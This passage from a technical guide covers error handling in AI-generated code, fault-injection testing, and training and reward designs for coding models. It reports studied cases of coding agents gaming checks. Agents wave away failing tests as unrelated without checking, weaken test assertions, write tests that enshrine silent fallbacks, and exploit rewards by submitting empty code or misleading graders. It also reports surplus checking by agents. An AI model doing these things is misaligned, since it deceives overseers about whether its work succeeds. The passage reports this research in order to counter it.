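The results for AI reviewers described earlier all come from old models or single cases, so they give only indirect hints of how a current model would do. One AI reviewer seems to have prompted the quick fix in ArchiveBox, a little over half of GPT-4's reports of retry bugs were real, and ChatGPT did poorly at judging exception handling when asked a general question.

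A team can run the missing experiment on its own code. It could take 40 merged changes with sound error handling, plant a fault (such as a fallback that returns an empty list) in 20 of them, and give all 40 to its AI reviewer. The faults should include both missing clean-up and bad handlers. Human reviewers can do the same exercise if nobody tells them what kind of fault to look for.

The team also needs to count false alarms, because they can outnumber the real finds even when the reviewer is fairly good. Suppose 100 of 1,000 handlers are bad, and the reviewer flags 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. It will report 80 real problems and 90 false ones. If each false alarm takes five minutes to dismiss, all 90 take seven and a half hours. That time is worth spending on payment code, but developers who find that most warnings are wrong may start to ignore all of them.

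### What to read first

Reviewers often read a change from top to bottom, so they reach the error paths when their attention is fading. Handlers are a good place to start because there are usually few of them. At the company He et al. studied, the median AI-labelled pull request changed only 66 lines.

1. **Each handler in the change.** Name the error it deals with and the call that can raise it. If nobody can name one, remove the handler.
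2. **What the caller receives after the error.** Look for 0, `None`, an empty list or a status of "ok", and ask whether the caller could mistake it for a real result.
3. **Everything inside the `try` block.** If it contains five calls and the handler was written for one, move the other four out.
4. **Retries.** Check for a limit, a growing pause and errors that will never go away. If the operation writes something, find out what happens when it succeeds but the reply is lost.
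5. **Calls that can fail but have no handler.** Look for anything the function leaves open or half finished, such as 39 orders imported out of 100.
6. **The tests.** Find the one that makes the error happen. If there isn't one, nobody has seen the handler work.

The third version of `get_price` passes every linter described here but fails at step 2, where the reviewer asks what the checkout page does with a price of 0 and finds that it ships the order. An import that stops after 39 orders has no handler for a linter or reviewer to examine, so it isn't caught before step 5.

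## Testing error paths and injecting faults

In 11 of the 48 catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied (23%), any test that ran the faulty handler would have exposed the mistake.

### Working back from the handler

Testers usually run the whole system, give it some work, make something fail and watch what happens. Yuan and colleagues suggest starting with an error handler instead, finding out which error leads to it, and writing a test that causes that error.

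The HBase handler that aborted because a region was already open is easier to test directly. Its exception occurred only if a server died just as the master was recording that the server had opened the region. Instead of having to kill a server at exactly that moment, a tester can replace the recording step with a stand-in that raises the same exception.

A unit test (a short automatic test of one part of a program) could reproduce 77% of the 198 failures in the study, and 98% could be reproduced with no more than three machines. Tests can also run some code that seems to need a system that has been running for months, for example by forcing HBase to split a region.

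To work this way, a team needs a list of the handlers that no test has run. For Python, a tool called coverage.py records which lines a test run executes. After `coverage run --source=shop -m pytest` and `coverage json`, this script prints the list:

```python
import ast, json

with open("coverage.json") as f:
    report = json.load(f)

for path, data in report["files"].items():
    ran = set(data["executed_lines"])
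    with open(path, encoding="utf-8") as f:
        tree = ast.parse(f.read())
    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        if isinstance(node, ast.ExceptHandler):
            if node.body[0].lineno not in ran:
                print(f"{path}:{node.lineno} never ran")
```

The `--source` option makes the report include files that no test loads, which is where many of these handlers will be.

### A test for the price lookup

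To test `get_price`, the tester replaces the database with a stand-in that always fails:

```python
import pytest

class BrokenDatabase:
    def query(self, sql, *args):
        raise ConnectionError("database is down")

def test_outage_reaches_the_caller():
    with pytest.raises(ConnectionError):
        get_price(BrokenDatabase(), 17)
```

The test passes only if `get_price` raises a `ConnectionError`. It fails for every version that returns 0, including the one that passes all the linters, and for the version that only logs the error. The version with the bounded retry passes after 0.6 seconds of pauses.

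Without the `pytest.raises` line, a test could call `get_price`, ignore the result and pass, and coverage.py would still report that the handler had run. Another 12 of the catastrophic failures came from handlers that ignored the error or only logged it. Running those handlers would not have exposed the bugs, because the handlers finished normally. To catch such bugs, a test has to check what the caller receives or what state the data is in.

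Propagating the error is right only if a caller handles it, so the checkout page needs its own test. That test can load the page with a `BrokenDatabase` and check that the customer sees an apology and that the shop records no order.

A stand-in raises whatever exception the tester chose, which may not be the one the real library raises. Many database libraries raise their own exception types during an outage instead of Python's `ConnectionError`. If the shop's library does, a handler for `ConnectionError` could pass every test here and never run in production. It is therefore worth switching off a real test database once to see what the library raises.

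*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a similar mistake in a personal-assistant system that Wu built and runs. One function looked for a registry file in three places, but the production system kept the file in a fourth. Without the file, the function silently ran without its filter for five days. Its tests passed the whole time because their sample files followed the same wrong layout.

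### How much of their error handling agents test

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral et al., 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python. Of the 4,387 that changed the program itself and not just its tests, 49.6% also changed test files. The share may be higher now. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) used the same public collection and found that the share of all agent pull requests that changed a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July.

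A pull request can change a test file without any test running the new code. Dipongkor and colleagues therefore ran each project's whole test suite on merged pull requests and recorded which of the agent's added lines it executed. Where the agent had changed tests, they removed those changes and ran the suite again to see which lines the existing tests executed on their own. They could build and measure only some of the projects, which left 213 Java and 1,664 Python pull requests.

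Existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines agents added in Java and 27.0% in Python. In pull requests where the agent also changed tests, the test changes raised average coverage from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. But coverage rose in only 35.9% of those Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. About three quarters of the Python pull requests with no gain added tests, but those tests ran code other than the agent's change.

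The team then sorted the added lines by type and counted how many no test had run:

| Type of added line | Missed in Python | Missed in Java | Lines counted (Python / Java) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `try` and `catch` | 81.0% | 86.0% | 1,356 / 43 |
| Raising an exception | 82.3% | 67.5% | 536 / 80 |
| Method call | 73.6% | 36.7% | 4,516 / 403 |
| Assignment | 63.1% | 16.1% | 9,472 / 671 |

In Java, the gap between error handling and ordinary code is large, but it is based on 43 lines, of which tests missed 37. If those lines were independent, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 93%. The range is probably wider, because lines from the same pull request are not independent. The Java projects the team could measure were also smaller and less popular than the rest.

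The Python data include plenty of lines, but the gap is much smaller because tests also missed nearly three quarters of the method calls. Python runs a file's import lines when a test loads the file, yet 58.4% of the import lines that agents added never ran. Either the tests never loaded most of these files, or some test suites didn't work properly in the researchers' setup.

As a rough correction, if 41.6% of all added lines were in files that a test loaded, then tests ran about 46% of the `try` and `except` lines in those files, 63% of the method calls and 89% of the assignments. Error handling still has the lowest coverage, but files that no test loaded account for most of the 81%.

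The team labelled each line by the innermost syntax around it, so a `return 0` in an `except` block probably counts as a return statement rather than exception handling. Tests may also have missed more than 81% of the `except` branches, because Python runs the `try:` line even when nothing goes wrong.

### What human tests cover

The study has no human comparison. The closest is *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (Lima, Rocha and colleagues, 2021), which measured 27 Java libraries that developers had maintained for more than ten years. In the median library, tests ran 82% of the code overall but only 45% of the code in `catch` blocks and 43% of the statements that throw exceptions.

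The agents' 86% miss rate in Java is worse than the median library's 55%, but it is within the human range. In 5 of the 26 libraries with `catch` blocks, tests missed at least 86% of the code in them, and in two they missed 97%. Lima and colleagues measured whole codebases, whose developers had years to add tests, while the agents' figure covers only new lines, so a fair comparison would apply Dipongkor's measurement to newly merged human pull requests from the same projects.

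In *How Java Programmers Test Exceptional Behavior*, Marcilio and Furia examined 1,157 popular Java projects with over 1.1 million tests. About 66% of the projects had at least one test that expects an exception, and such tests were 13% of the total. They cite an earlier study by Dalton and colleagues, which found such tests in 61% of 417 Java projects.

Those shares may overstate how much humans test handlers. A test that expects an exception from a function checks that the function raises it, but doesn't check the code that later catches it. Only 2% of the exception tests involved an exception type defined by an outside library, although Java's standard exceptions cover many outside failures too.

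*Exceptional Behaviors* (Hora and Fraser, 2026) recorded every exception raised while the test suites of 25 Python systems ran, including those the code caught itself. Of the 5,372 methods that ran, 21.4% raised at least one exception, and the median such method did so in one call in ten. Human-written Python tests do trigger exceptions, but many of these exceptions aren't failures. One function in Flask, a web framework, raised a `ValueError` in 441 of 448 calls because it uses that exception to detect that one file path isn't inside another.

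None of these studies shows how often people test for a lost connection or a full disk, but such tests were rare in the Java systems that Stoica's team examined.

### Making every call fail in turn

Starting from existing handlers can't find a handler that nobody wrote. Fault injection (deliberately causing errors in a running program) can, because it starts from the calls that might fail. The `import_orders` function from earlier has no handler for a failed insert, so this test makes each insert fail in turn:

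```python
class FailingStore:
    def __init__(self, fail_on):
        self.fail_on = fail_on
        self.calls = 0
        self.rows = []

    def insert(self, table, row):
        self.calls += 1
        if self.calls == self.fail_on:
            raise ConnectionError("injected")
        self.rows.append(row)

@pytest.mark.parametrize("fail_on", [1, 2, 3, 4, 5])
def test_failed_import_leaves_nothing_behind(fail_on):
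    db = FailingStore(fail_on)
    with pytest.raises(ConnectionError):
        import_orders("five_orders.json", db)
    assert db.rows == []
```

As written, `import_orders` passes when the first insert fails, because the database is still empty, but it fails the other four cases. A tester who tried only the first call would have missed the bug. The usual fix is to put the inserts in a transaction, so that the database undoes all of them after an error. The stand-in would then have to imitate that rollback.

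Tools can do the same for a whole program. Wasabi, described earlier, does so for retry code. Yuan and colleagues describe two older tools that aren't limited to retries. LFI makes calls fail at the boundary between a program and its libraries, and skips injections that would repeat an earlier one. FATE and DESTINI inject combinations of several errors, which matters because a second error can arrive while the program is still recovering from the first. In chaos engineering, engineers cause failures such as the loss of a server in a complete system, often the one in production.

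### Why random faults miss rare states

Hadoop's developers already had their own error-injection tool, so the Hadoop failures in the 2014 study are ones that it missed. The HBase abort shows how such a tool can miss a bug. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test runs a three-server cluster for ten minutes and kills one server at a random moment, and that the bug appears only if the right server dies within a particular 50 milliseconds. Each run then has a 1 in 36,000 chance of triggering the bug, so finding it would take about 250 days of machine time on average. Real failures often need more than one such coincidence. Yuan and colleagues found that 77% of the failures needed at least two events, and in 88% of those the order mattered.

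Failures that spread from machine to machine are harder still to test for. *CSNAKE* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) analyses an Amazon Web Services outage of 30 July 2024. During a routine upgrade, a cluster management program restarted some servers and moved their data to others. Because of a bug, it put all the low-traffic pieces of data on a few servers. Each server reports on every piece it holds, so these servers sent very large reports. The reports took so long to process that the program marked the servers as unhealthy, removed them and moved their data to other servers, whose reports then also grew too large.

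Killing one server would have exposed this bug, but only in a test that had both low-traffic pieces of data and servers that each held a great many pieces. CSnake does not need such a test. It injects one fault at a time into a system's existing tests and compares each run with the same test without the fault. One test might show that losing a server leads to a bad distribution of data, and another that slow reports lead to losing a server. CSnake joins these results into chains and looks for chains that lead back to where they started.

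Qian and colleagues ran CSnake on two versions of HDFS and on HBase, OZone and Flink, and found 15 new loops of this kind. Developers have confirmed five and fixed two. In one HBase case, no existing test contained all the conditions needed for the failure. CSnake checks only roughly whether the conditions in two tests could occur together, so some of the ten unconfirmed loops may be impossible in practice.

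A shop with one database doesn't need a tool like this. Its most likely feedback loop is a slow database that gets slower because every failed lookup causes more queries. A test that counts the queries reaching the database during one failed lookup would reveal the nine that result when both the library and `get_price` retry. The test has to break the network connection underneath the database library, because a stand-in for the library would hide its retries.

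### Tests that agents write for their own code

Language models can write tests for exceptions too. exLong, presented in *A Tool for Generating Exceptional Behavior Tests With Large Language Models* (2025), is a tool for this. Causing the error is usually the easy part, and the harder part is knowing what should happen next. An agent that has written the `get_price` that returns 0 might read its own code and add this test:

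```python
def test_price_when_database_is_down():
    assert get_price(BrokenDatabase(), 17) == 0
```

The test reaches the handler, passes and raises coverage, but it will fail as soon as somebody fixes the bug. In training, a test like this would reward a model for writing the silent fallback.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*, measured how much an agent's own tests reveal about its code. Ten agents each built 73 features in steps, 263 steps in all, and nobody told them whether a step had passed the hidden tests. The agent's own final test run passed in 73.8% of the steps:

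| Agent's own final test run | Steps that passed the hidden tests of new behaviour |
|---|---|
| Passed | 52.7% |
| Failed | 45.2% |
| All steps | 50.4% |

Passing the agent's own tests barely changed the odds. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent in the study, the first two figures were 68.6% and 68.1%.

The agents' tests often covered the right behaviour but expected the wrong result. In 239 steps that did not directly follow a failed step, the agent's tests exercised every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests still failed. The most common reason was wrong logic or a misread specification. Wang and colleagues examined the first failed expectation in 60 of these steps. The specifications stated 34 of these expectations outright, and the other 26 followed from the specifications or the existing code, so the agents could have got them all right.

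In 18.1% of the failed steps, the hidden tests did not compile, often because a function was missing or had the wrong parameters. An agent with sound logic could fail this way by choosing a different function name. The tasks involved new features, not error handling in particular. Agents may do worse on error handling because a typical request doesn't mention it, so they have less to base an expected result on.

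Agents also readily dismissed failing tests. In 321 of the 367 steps that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it, but it had run the test on the starting code to check this in only 23. A team can require that check in the agent's instruction file.

People should therefore decide what happens after each error, and the agent can write the test code. For the shop, a short table is enough:

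| What fails | What must happen |
|---|---|
| The database, during a price lookup | The caller gets an error and the shop takes no order |
| The card | The order is marked "declined" and the page asks for another card |
| The connection to the payment service | The order stays "payment pending" and nobody charges the card again |
| Any insert during an import | No orders from that file remain |

A team can write the table before the agent starts. Zhong's team got good results when it had models restore missing exception code from tests, and the table gives the agent the same kind of information as those tests. Reviewers can also compare the tests with the table.

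### Breaking each check on purpose

Some tests check nothing. Wu's system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 daily checks. A function that summarised the daily results counted only checks with the status "fail". A check that crashed got the status "error", so the function left it out and reported that everything was in order.

A separate bug affected 67 of the checks. Their code was in a field with a different name from the one the program read, so for months the program ran empty code, which never fails, in place of each check.

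Wu discovered the 67 because of a rule that whoever adds a check must first break the thing it guards, see the check fail, and then undo the damage. One new check still passed after Wu deliberately broke the system. This is a single system described by its own operator, but the same kind of bug is easy to create elsewhere. For example, pytest by default ignores a file called `price_tests.py` because it looks only for names such as `test_price.py` or `price_test.py`.

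For the price lookup, the tester can do this in about a minute by putting back the `except Exception` that returns 0, confirming that the outage test fails, and restoring the correct version. The test runner should also count a crashed test as a failure and report any skipped tests.

Mutation testing automates this by making many small changes to a program, one at a time, and counting how many cause a test to fail. Lima and colleagues made 12,331 such changes to the error handling in the 27 libraries they studied, for example by deleting a `catch` block, a `finally` block or the statement that throws an exception. The tests detected 68% of the changes and were particularly poor at detecting changes to `finally` blocks.

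The 68% is probably too high. In the BCEL library, tests ran 13% of the code in `catch` blocks, yet the study counts 83% of the deleted `catch` blocks as detected. Tests can't detect the deletion of a handler they never run. Java code that neither catches nor declares a checked exception doesn't compile, so many of the deletions counted as detected may only have caused compile errors.

Python has no such rule, so only tests can detect these faults. For each handler in a pull request, an agent could run the tests with the handler deleted, with it swallowing the error, and with any `finally` block removed. A pull request with two handlers would need about six runs. Any run that still passes shows that a test is missing or too weak.

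These methods only test for errors that somebody has thought of. Wu found that the daily checks in place at the time could not have fully prevented any of the system's first 15 incidents, but the checks that Wu added after each incident would now at least partly block 13 of them from recurring. People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the system's output and noticing something odd. When that happens, the team should write a test that forces the same error, then break the repaired code once to confirm that the test fails.

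## Changing the training data and the rewards

A company that trains models, or a team that fine-tunes an open one, can try to change how the model writes error handlers instead of correcting its code afterwards. Researchers have used training to address security flaws, bad naming and needless test runs, with clear effects on small models. Nobody appears to have published similar work on error handlers, so the evidence that it would help there comes only from those related problems.

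### Removing flawed code from the training data

Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, tested whether a model writes better code when its training data has fewer flaws. They started from DeepSeek-Coder, a small open pretrained model with 1.3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy on 4.4 million public Python functions, each paired with a description. They fine-tuned a second copy on the same data after removing every function that Semgrep, a static analysis tool, flagged (5%) or could not parse (0.8%). Both copies then wrote the same 551,641 functions.

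| | Full data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with a flagged problem | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Flagged problems in total | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Functions with syntax errors | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Problems solved on HumanEval, a coding test | 51% | 50% |

Filtering cut the flawed functions by more than half without a significant loss of correctness. However, Semgrep did both the filtering and the measuring, so the result covers only patterns it can recognise. The team read 400 of its findings and judged 97.75% of them right, but that check doesn't show how many flaws Semgrep missed.

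Of the 686 rules, 582 concerned security, and error handlers were not a target. The closest rules flag programs that ignore a failed web request, ignore the exit status of another program they started, or never close a file. The paper gives no separate counts for these rules after filtering. Problems in the "correctness" category, which includes unchecked exit statuses, fell by only about a third, while total problems fell by 69%.

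Filtering also can't remove flaws that the model introduces on its own. The most common problems in the generated code included method calls without parentheses and `if` statements whose two branches do the same thing, both of which are rare in human-written code.

### Rewriting it instead

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Code, Better Models*, repaired flawed functions instead of deleting them. They ran SonarQube, another static analysis tool, on 450,000 Python functions and got 203,180 warnings. They then had a language model rewrite the code behind each warning, which removed 91.6% of the warnings. Finally, they fine-tuned three models of 6.7 to 16 billion parameters, once on the original functions and once on the rewritten ones, and had each version write 1,000 functions.

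The models trained on rewritten code produced 61% to 83% fewer warnings than those trained on the originals. They also filled in a missing line more accurately, and the best of them was right 88% of the time instead of 79%.

About two thirds of the original warnings were for breaking a naming convention. The closest category to swallowed errors, at 1.2% of the warnings, was blocks containing only `pass`, which can be empty `if` blocks as well as empty `except` blocks. The number of such blocks in the three models' generated code went from 1, 1 and 12 to 1, 0 and 0, which is too few to conclude anything about handlers.

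Xue and colleagues reran the tests of 50 projects to check that the rewrites had not broken the code. About 91% of the rewrites passed, including 98% (107 of 109) of those for empty blocks. That would be weak evidence that rewritten handlers are correct, because tests often miss handlers. A rewrite could turn a correct empty handler into one that crashes the program without failing any test.

Both teams fine-tuned models already pretrained on uncleaned code. Filtering the pretraining data might help more, since the model would never learn the habit, but neither experiment tested this. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of research on the link between training data and model output, notes that the training method, the prompt and the surrounding software also affect what a model writes.

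### A handler filter would also remove good code

Empty handlers are in one respect harder to filter out of training data than code that allows SQL injection (where an attacker's input runs as a database command), because an empty handler is sometimes correct. The one shown earlier, for example, rightly ignores a missing cache file. If a collection has 100,000 empty handlers and 40,000 of them are correct, a filter that deletes them all leaves the model no examples of when to use one. The model might then write code that logs an error, or crashes, whenever a file it tries to delete is already gone.

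Deleting whole functions, as Improta's team did, would also leave fewer of the examples the model most needs, because functions with bad handlers mostly use files, networks or databases. The team excluded all test functions as well, to concentrate on production code. For error handling that would be a mistake, because tests that force an error are among the few places where the correct behaviour is written down.

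Rewriting avoids some of this if the model is allowed to leave a flagged handler unchanged. At least once in Xue's study, the model left flagged code alone. SonarQube had flagged a function for using both `return` and `yield`, which was an error in old versions of Python, but the model recognised newer syntax in the function and didn't change it. A handler filter could work the same way, with the language model naming the error and either repairing the handler or giving a reason to keep it. People would need to label a sample of its decisions, including the handlers it kept.

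### Rewarding code that survives a fault

Reinforcement learning is the next chance to intervene. Tests that cause errors can make propagating them the better strategy for the model, as the earlier arithmetic showed. The training environment would make the database fail, run the model's `get_price`, and give a reward only if the caller receives an error.

Much of the infrastructure already exists, but researchers built it to study how agents behave when their own tools fail. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes an environment with real files, real databases and a local web server. Each task specifies which tool call will fail and can still be completed another way. *OccuBench* (2026) uses a language model to simulate the environment and distinguishes faults that produce an error message from faults that silently return incomplete or outdated data.

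*Agent Meltdowns* (2026) has the most useful design for testing handlers. Its container can drop or delay network requests by intercepting a program's calls to the operating system or standard libraries, and it can fake error replies from websites. Running the model's code in such a container during training would expose the code to the exceptions that its real libraries raise.

A model could pass the database test without learning much:

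```python
def get_price(db, product_id):
    try:
        row = db.query("SELECT price FROM products WHERE id = ?", product_id)
        return row["price"]
    except ConnectionError:
        raise
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

This version propagates the one error the tests cause and hides all the others, including those from a misspelled column name. The faults therefore have to vary, and some should be absent from the model's training. The tasks also need cases where the right response is to recover. If every fault test expects an exception, the model can score full marks by never writing a handler.

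The model shouldn't see or write these tests. *LEGO-RL* describes the usual defence of withholding the tests until grading and undoing any changes the agent made to test files. Letting the model write its own fault tests looks risky. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) examined 660 tests that used stand-ins, written by a DeepSeek model and three agents built on it. Among the agents' failures, 67% in Java and 82% in Python involved the checks on how the code used the stand-in, which were often missing. The agents tended to get a failing test to run by weakening or dropping the strict checks.

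The weight of a fault test also matters. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) argues for partial credit, because when every attempt at a hard task fails, a pass/fail reward gives the model nothing to learn from. In one example, an attempt missed a single requirement and failed 16 of 137 tests, so it would lose about 12% of the reward. If only one of the 137 tests covers error handling, a model that swallows the error loses less than 1%, and it may gain more than that by hiding its own mistakes. Partial-credit rewards should therefore give fault tests a large fixed share of the reward.

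### Static checks as part of the reward

Static analysis is faster than running tests, and it can help even with ordinary correctness. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards on four models. A reward from static checking alone improved three of the models and cut training time by up to half for some.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, combined the two signals. Half of the reward was the share of tests passed, and the other half depended on whether a detector found no flaw. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with up to 7 billion parameters. These are the results for the largest on 85 database tasks, where the flaw was SQL injection:

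| Reward | Passed the tests | No flaw found | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65% | 88% | 59% |
| Tests only | 87% | 6% | 4% |
| Detector only | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| Tests and detector | 86% | 100% | 86% |

Rewarding the model only for passing tests made it much better at passing them and almost eliminated safe code. This is the closest thing to experimental support for the idea that test rewards can spread a flaw the tests don't detect. But on one set of tasks, where the detector looked for type errors, the share of clean code stayed at about 15% under the same reward.

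In an early experiment with a detector-only reward, the model learned to submit empty programs or comments, which contain no flaws. On the type-error tasks, the smallest model reached 99.8% clean code this way, but its pass rate fell from 20% to 4%.

Yao and colleagues looked for security flaws and type errors, and their reward could encourage bad error handlers. A program that crashes scores −1, but one that catches its own error and returns a made-up value avoids the penalty and, if the detector finds nothing wrong, scores 0.5 without passing any tests.

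*SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a scale with the same weakness. A program scores 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without a runtime error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the tests. Wrapping a broken program in `except Exception: print(0)` would triple its score from 0.2 to 0.6. The scale is meant to give a weak model some credit for progress, which is reasonable, but it is unsuitable for training a model on error handling without changes.

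Adding a linter's rule against broad catches would not solve the problem alone. Suppose a solution earns 1 for passing all its tests and loses 0.2 for a linter warning:

| `get_price` | Ordinary tests | Ordinary tests and linter | Ordinary tests and a database failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagates the error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Broad catch, returns 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Named exceptions, returns 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

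The linter penalty removes the broad catch but leaves the model free to name its exceptions and still give the goods away.

### Graders that read the code

A language model acting as grader could judge whether the caller can tell that the price is made up, which a linter can't do. Developers already use such graders in training, mostly to judge how an agent works. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a grader that looks at how the agent diagnoses a fault, checks its fix and uses its tools. Without specific training, the grader didn't apply the rules reliably, so the developers first trained it on examples that people had labelled. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) has a model write a separate list of weighted criteria for each task, such as which function should change and what must stay true afterwards.

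Neither list mentions error handlers, but both could include them. For example, a criterion for the shop might be "when the payment service times out, the order stays pending". *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tells its graders to avoid vague criteria such as "best practice" unless they define the evidence, and not to reward an approach merely because most attempts share it. Both instructions would suit criteria for handlers, and the second matters if most attempts swallow the error.

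The model being trained could learn to persuade the grader with comments such as "safe to ignore, the caller checks for 0", which are easy to write and may be false. The grader should therefore see the calling code, and the developers should compare a sample of its verdicts with what the code does when the error occurs.

### Why a reward misses choices that don't affect the result

*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* studies a related habit, in which agents run more tests and checks than a task needs. Suppose a user asks an agent to run one test and report the result, and the test passes. The agent can submit its answer or run the test again, and it completes the task either way. The researchers call such a moment a silent fork.

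An outcome reward teaches the model nothing at a silent fork, because every action there has the same chance of success, *c*. The average update is the sum, over all actions, of the change in each action's probability times its value. Here every value is *c*, so the sum is *c* times the total change in the probabilities, which is zero because probabilities always add up to 1.

To reduce surplus checks, the researchers added a rule-based checker to the reward, so that a run received a reward of 1 only if it succeeded and contained none. They trained for 12 rounds with GRPO, which learns from differences in reward between several attempts at the same task. On tasks that didn't say how much checking to do, the share of runs with too much went from 59.4% to 64.6%, a change small enough to be chance.

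The reward failed because it required an entire run to be free of surplus checks. If a run contains five silent forks and the model chooses well at each with probability 0.5, only one run in 32 is clean, and there is an 83% chance that a group of six attempts contains no clean run. All six attempts then get a reward of 0, and the model learns nothing from them. In the actual training, 71% of the groups for these tasks had identical rewards, and in 56% every reward was zero. All-zero groups were more common when runs were longer, making up 26% of the groups whose typical run had at most four commands and 85% of those with more than 15.

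### Training at the turning point

The researchers then applied the checker's judgment at the fork itself. Their method, ForkDPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. It works as follows:

1. Take a successful run and find the first surplus check.
2. Return the model to the moment just before it and sample 12 possible next actions.
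3. Choose the first one that does exactly what the task still requires, such as submitting the answer.
4. Train on the pair, with the chosen action as the better response and the surplus check as the worse one.

A good next action is much easier to find than a whole clean run. The 12 samples included a good next action at 264 of 317 forks. For the other 53, the researchers used a submission from a clean run of the same task.

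Training Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, on 488 pairs took under an hour, and the model was tested on 48 tasks from four projects it had not seen. On tasks with no stated limit, the share of runs with too much checking fell from 70.3% to 58.9%, and the median run shortened from 143 to 90 seconds. In a control that moved the pairs to random points in the same runs, the share fell only to 67.7%. *Focused-DPO* (2025) applies a similar idea within generated code, concentrating the pairs on the parts where a model is most likely to introduce a bug.

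The 11-point drop is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6 to 19.8 points. The GRPO experiment also started at 59.4% before any training, on the same 48 tasks with half as many runs. If it used the same untrained model, as it appears to have done, that model's rate varied between two evaluations by almost as much as ForkDPO changed it. The shorter runs are more convincing, as is the fall from 14 to 1 in the number of runs with repeated tests when the user had asked for a fixed number.

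Training also improved only the behaviors that the pairs covered. The model ran the entire test suite about as often as before, at 53%. When the instruction stated a limit, the number of runs with edits beyond the requested change rose from 7 to 14, and no pair covered that case.

### Correcting one mistake can cause the other

In an earlier round, the researchers used only pairs that discouraged surplus checks, and the model learned to do less of everything. It submitted up to 11.9% of test runs without the check the user had asked for, and its completion rate on tasks like those in training fell from 99% to 70%. Adding pairs that favored running a required check over submitting without it brought completion back to 99%. The final version still skipped the check in 1.6% of runs with a stated limit, compared with none before training.

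A penalty on catching errors would probably have the same effect. The easiest way for a model to avoid the penalty is to write no handlers at all, and its code would still pass ordinary tests. Anyone who trains against unneeded handlers therefore needs to include examples in which the program requires a handler, and to measure both unneeded and missing handlers.

### An experiment on handlers

The silent-fork study doesn't show that its method works on error handlers. Its checker looks for added guard code, such as a `try` block, in only three of the 368 tasks. In most of the others, it would flag such code only as an unrequested edit, whether or not the program needed it. At 316 of the 317 forks, neither action changed the project's files, whereas writing a handler always does. The researchers also excluded behaviour whose right amount depends on how serious a failure would be in production,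 which is true of most decisions about error handling.

However, the reasoning also applies to error handling. If no test makes the database fail, a model earns the same reward whether it propagates the error or returns 0, so the choice is a silent fork. To test the idea, a team could take solutions that pass their ordinary tests, inject faults, and find the first handler that hides an error or the first call that lacks a handler it needs. The team would then restart the model just before that code, sample alternatives, and pair the original with one that behaves correctly under the fault.

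The team would then train copies of one model in four ways and compare them with the untrained model:

- reinforcement learning with ordinary tests
- reinforcement learning with fault tests added
- preference pairs placed at the handlers
- the same number of pairs placed at random points

The evaluation should use projects and faults that weren't in the training, such as full disks if the training used dropped connections. For each copy, readers who don't know which copy wrote the code would label at least 300 calls that should propagate their errors and 300 that need a handler. The team would also record how many ordinary tests each copy passes, and evaluate the untrained model twice to see how much its rates vary by chance.

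If the explanation from the silent-fork study applies, the copy trained on ordinary tests should improve little, and pairs at the handlers should help more than pairs at random points. The fault tests might do as well as the pairs, because the two versions of `get_price` earn different rewards once a test makes the database fail. Fault tests would then be the simpler choice wherever a team can cause the fault, and the pairs could be kept for errors that are hard to reproduce.
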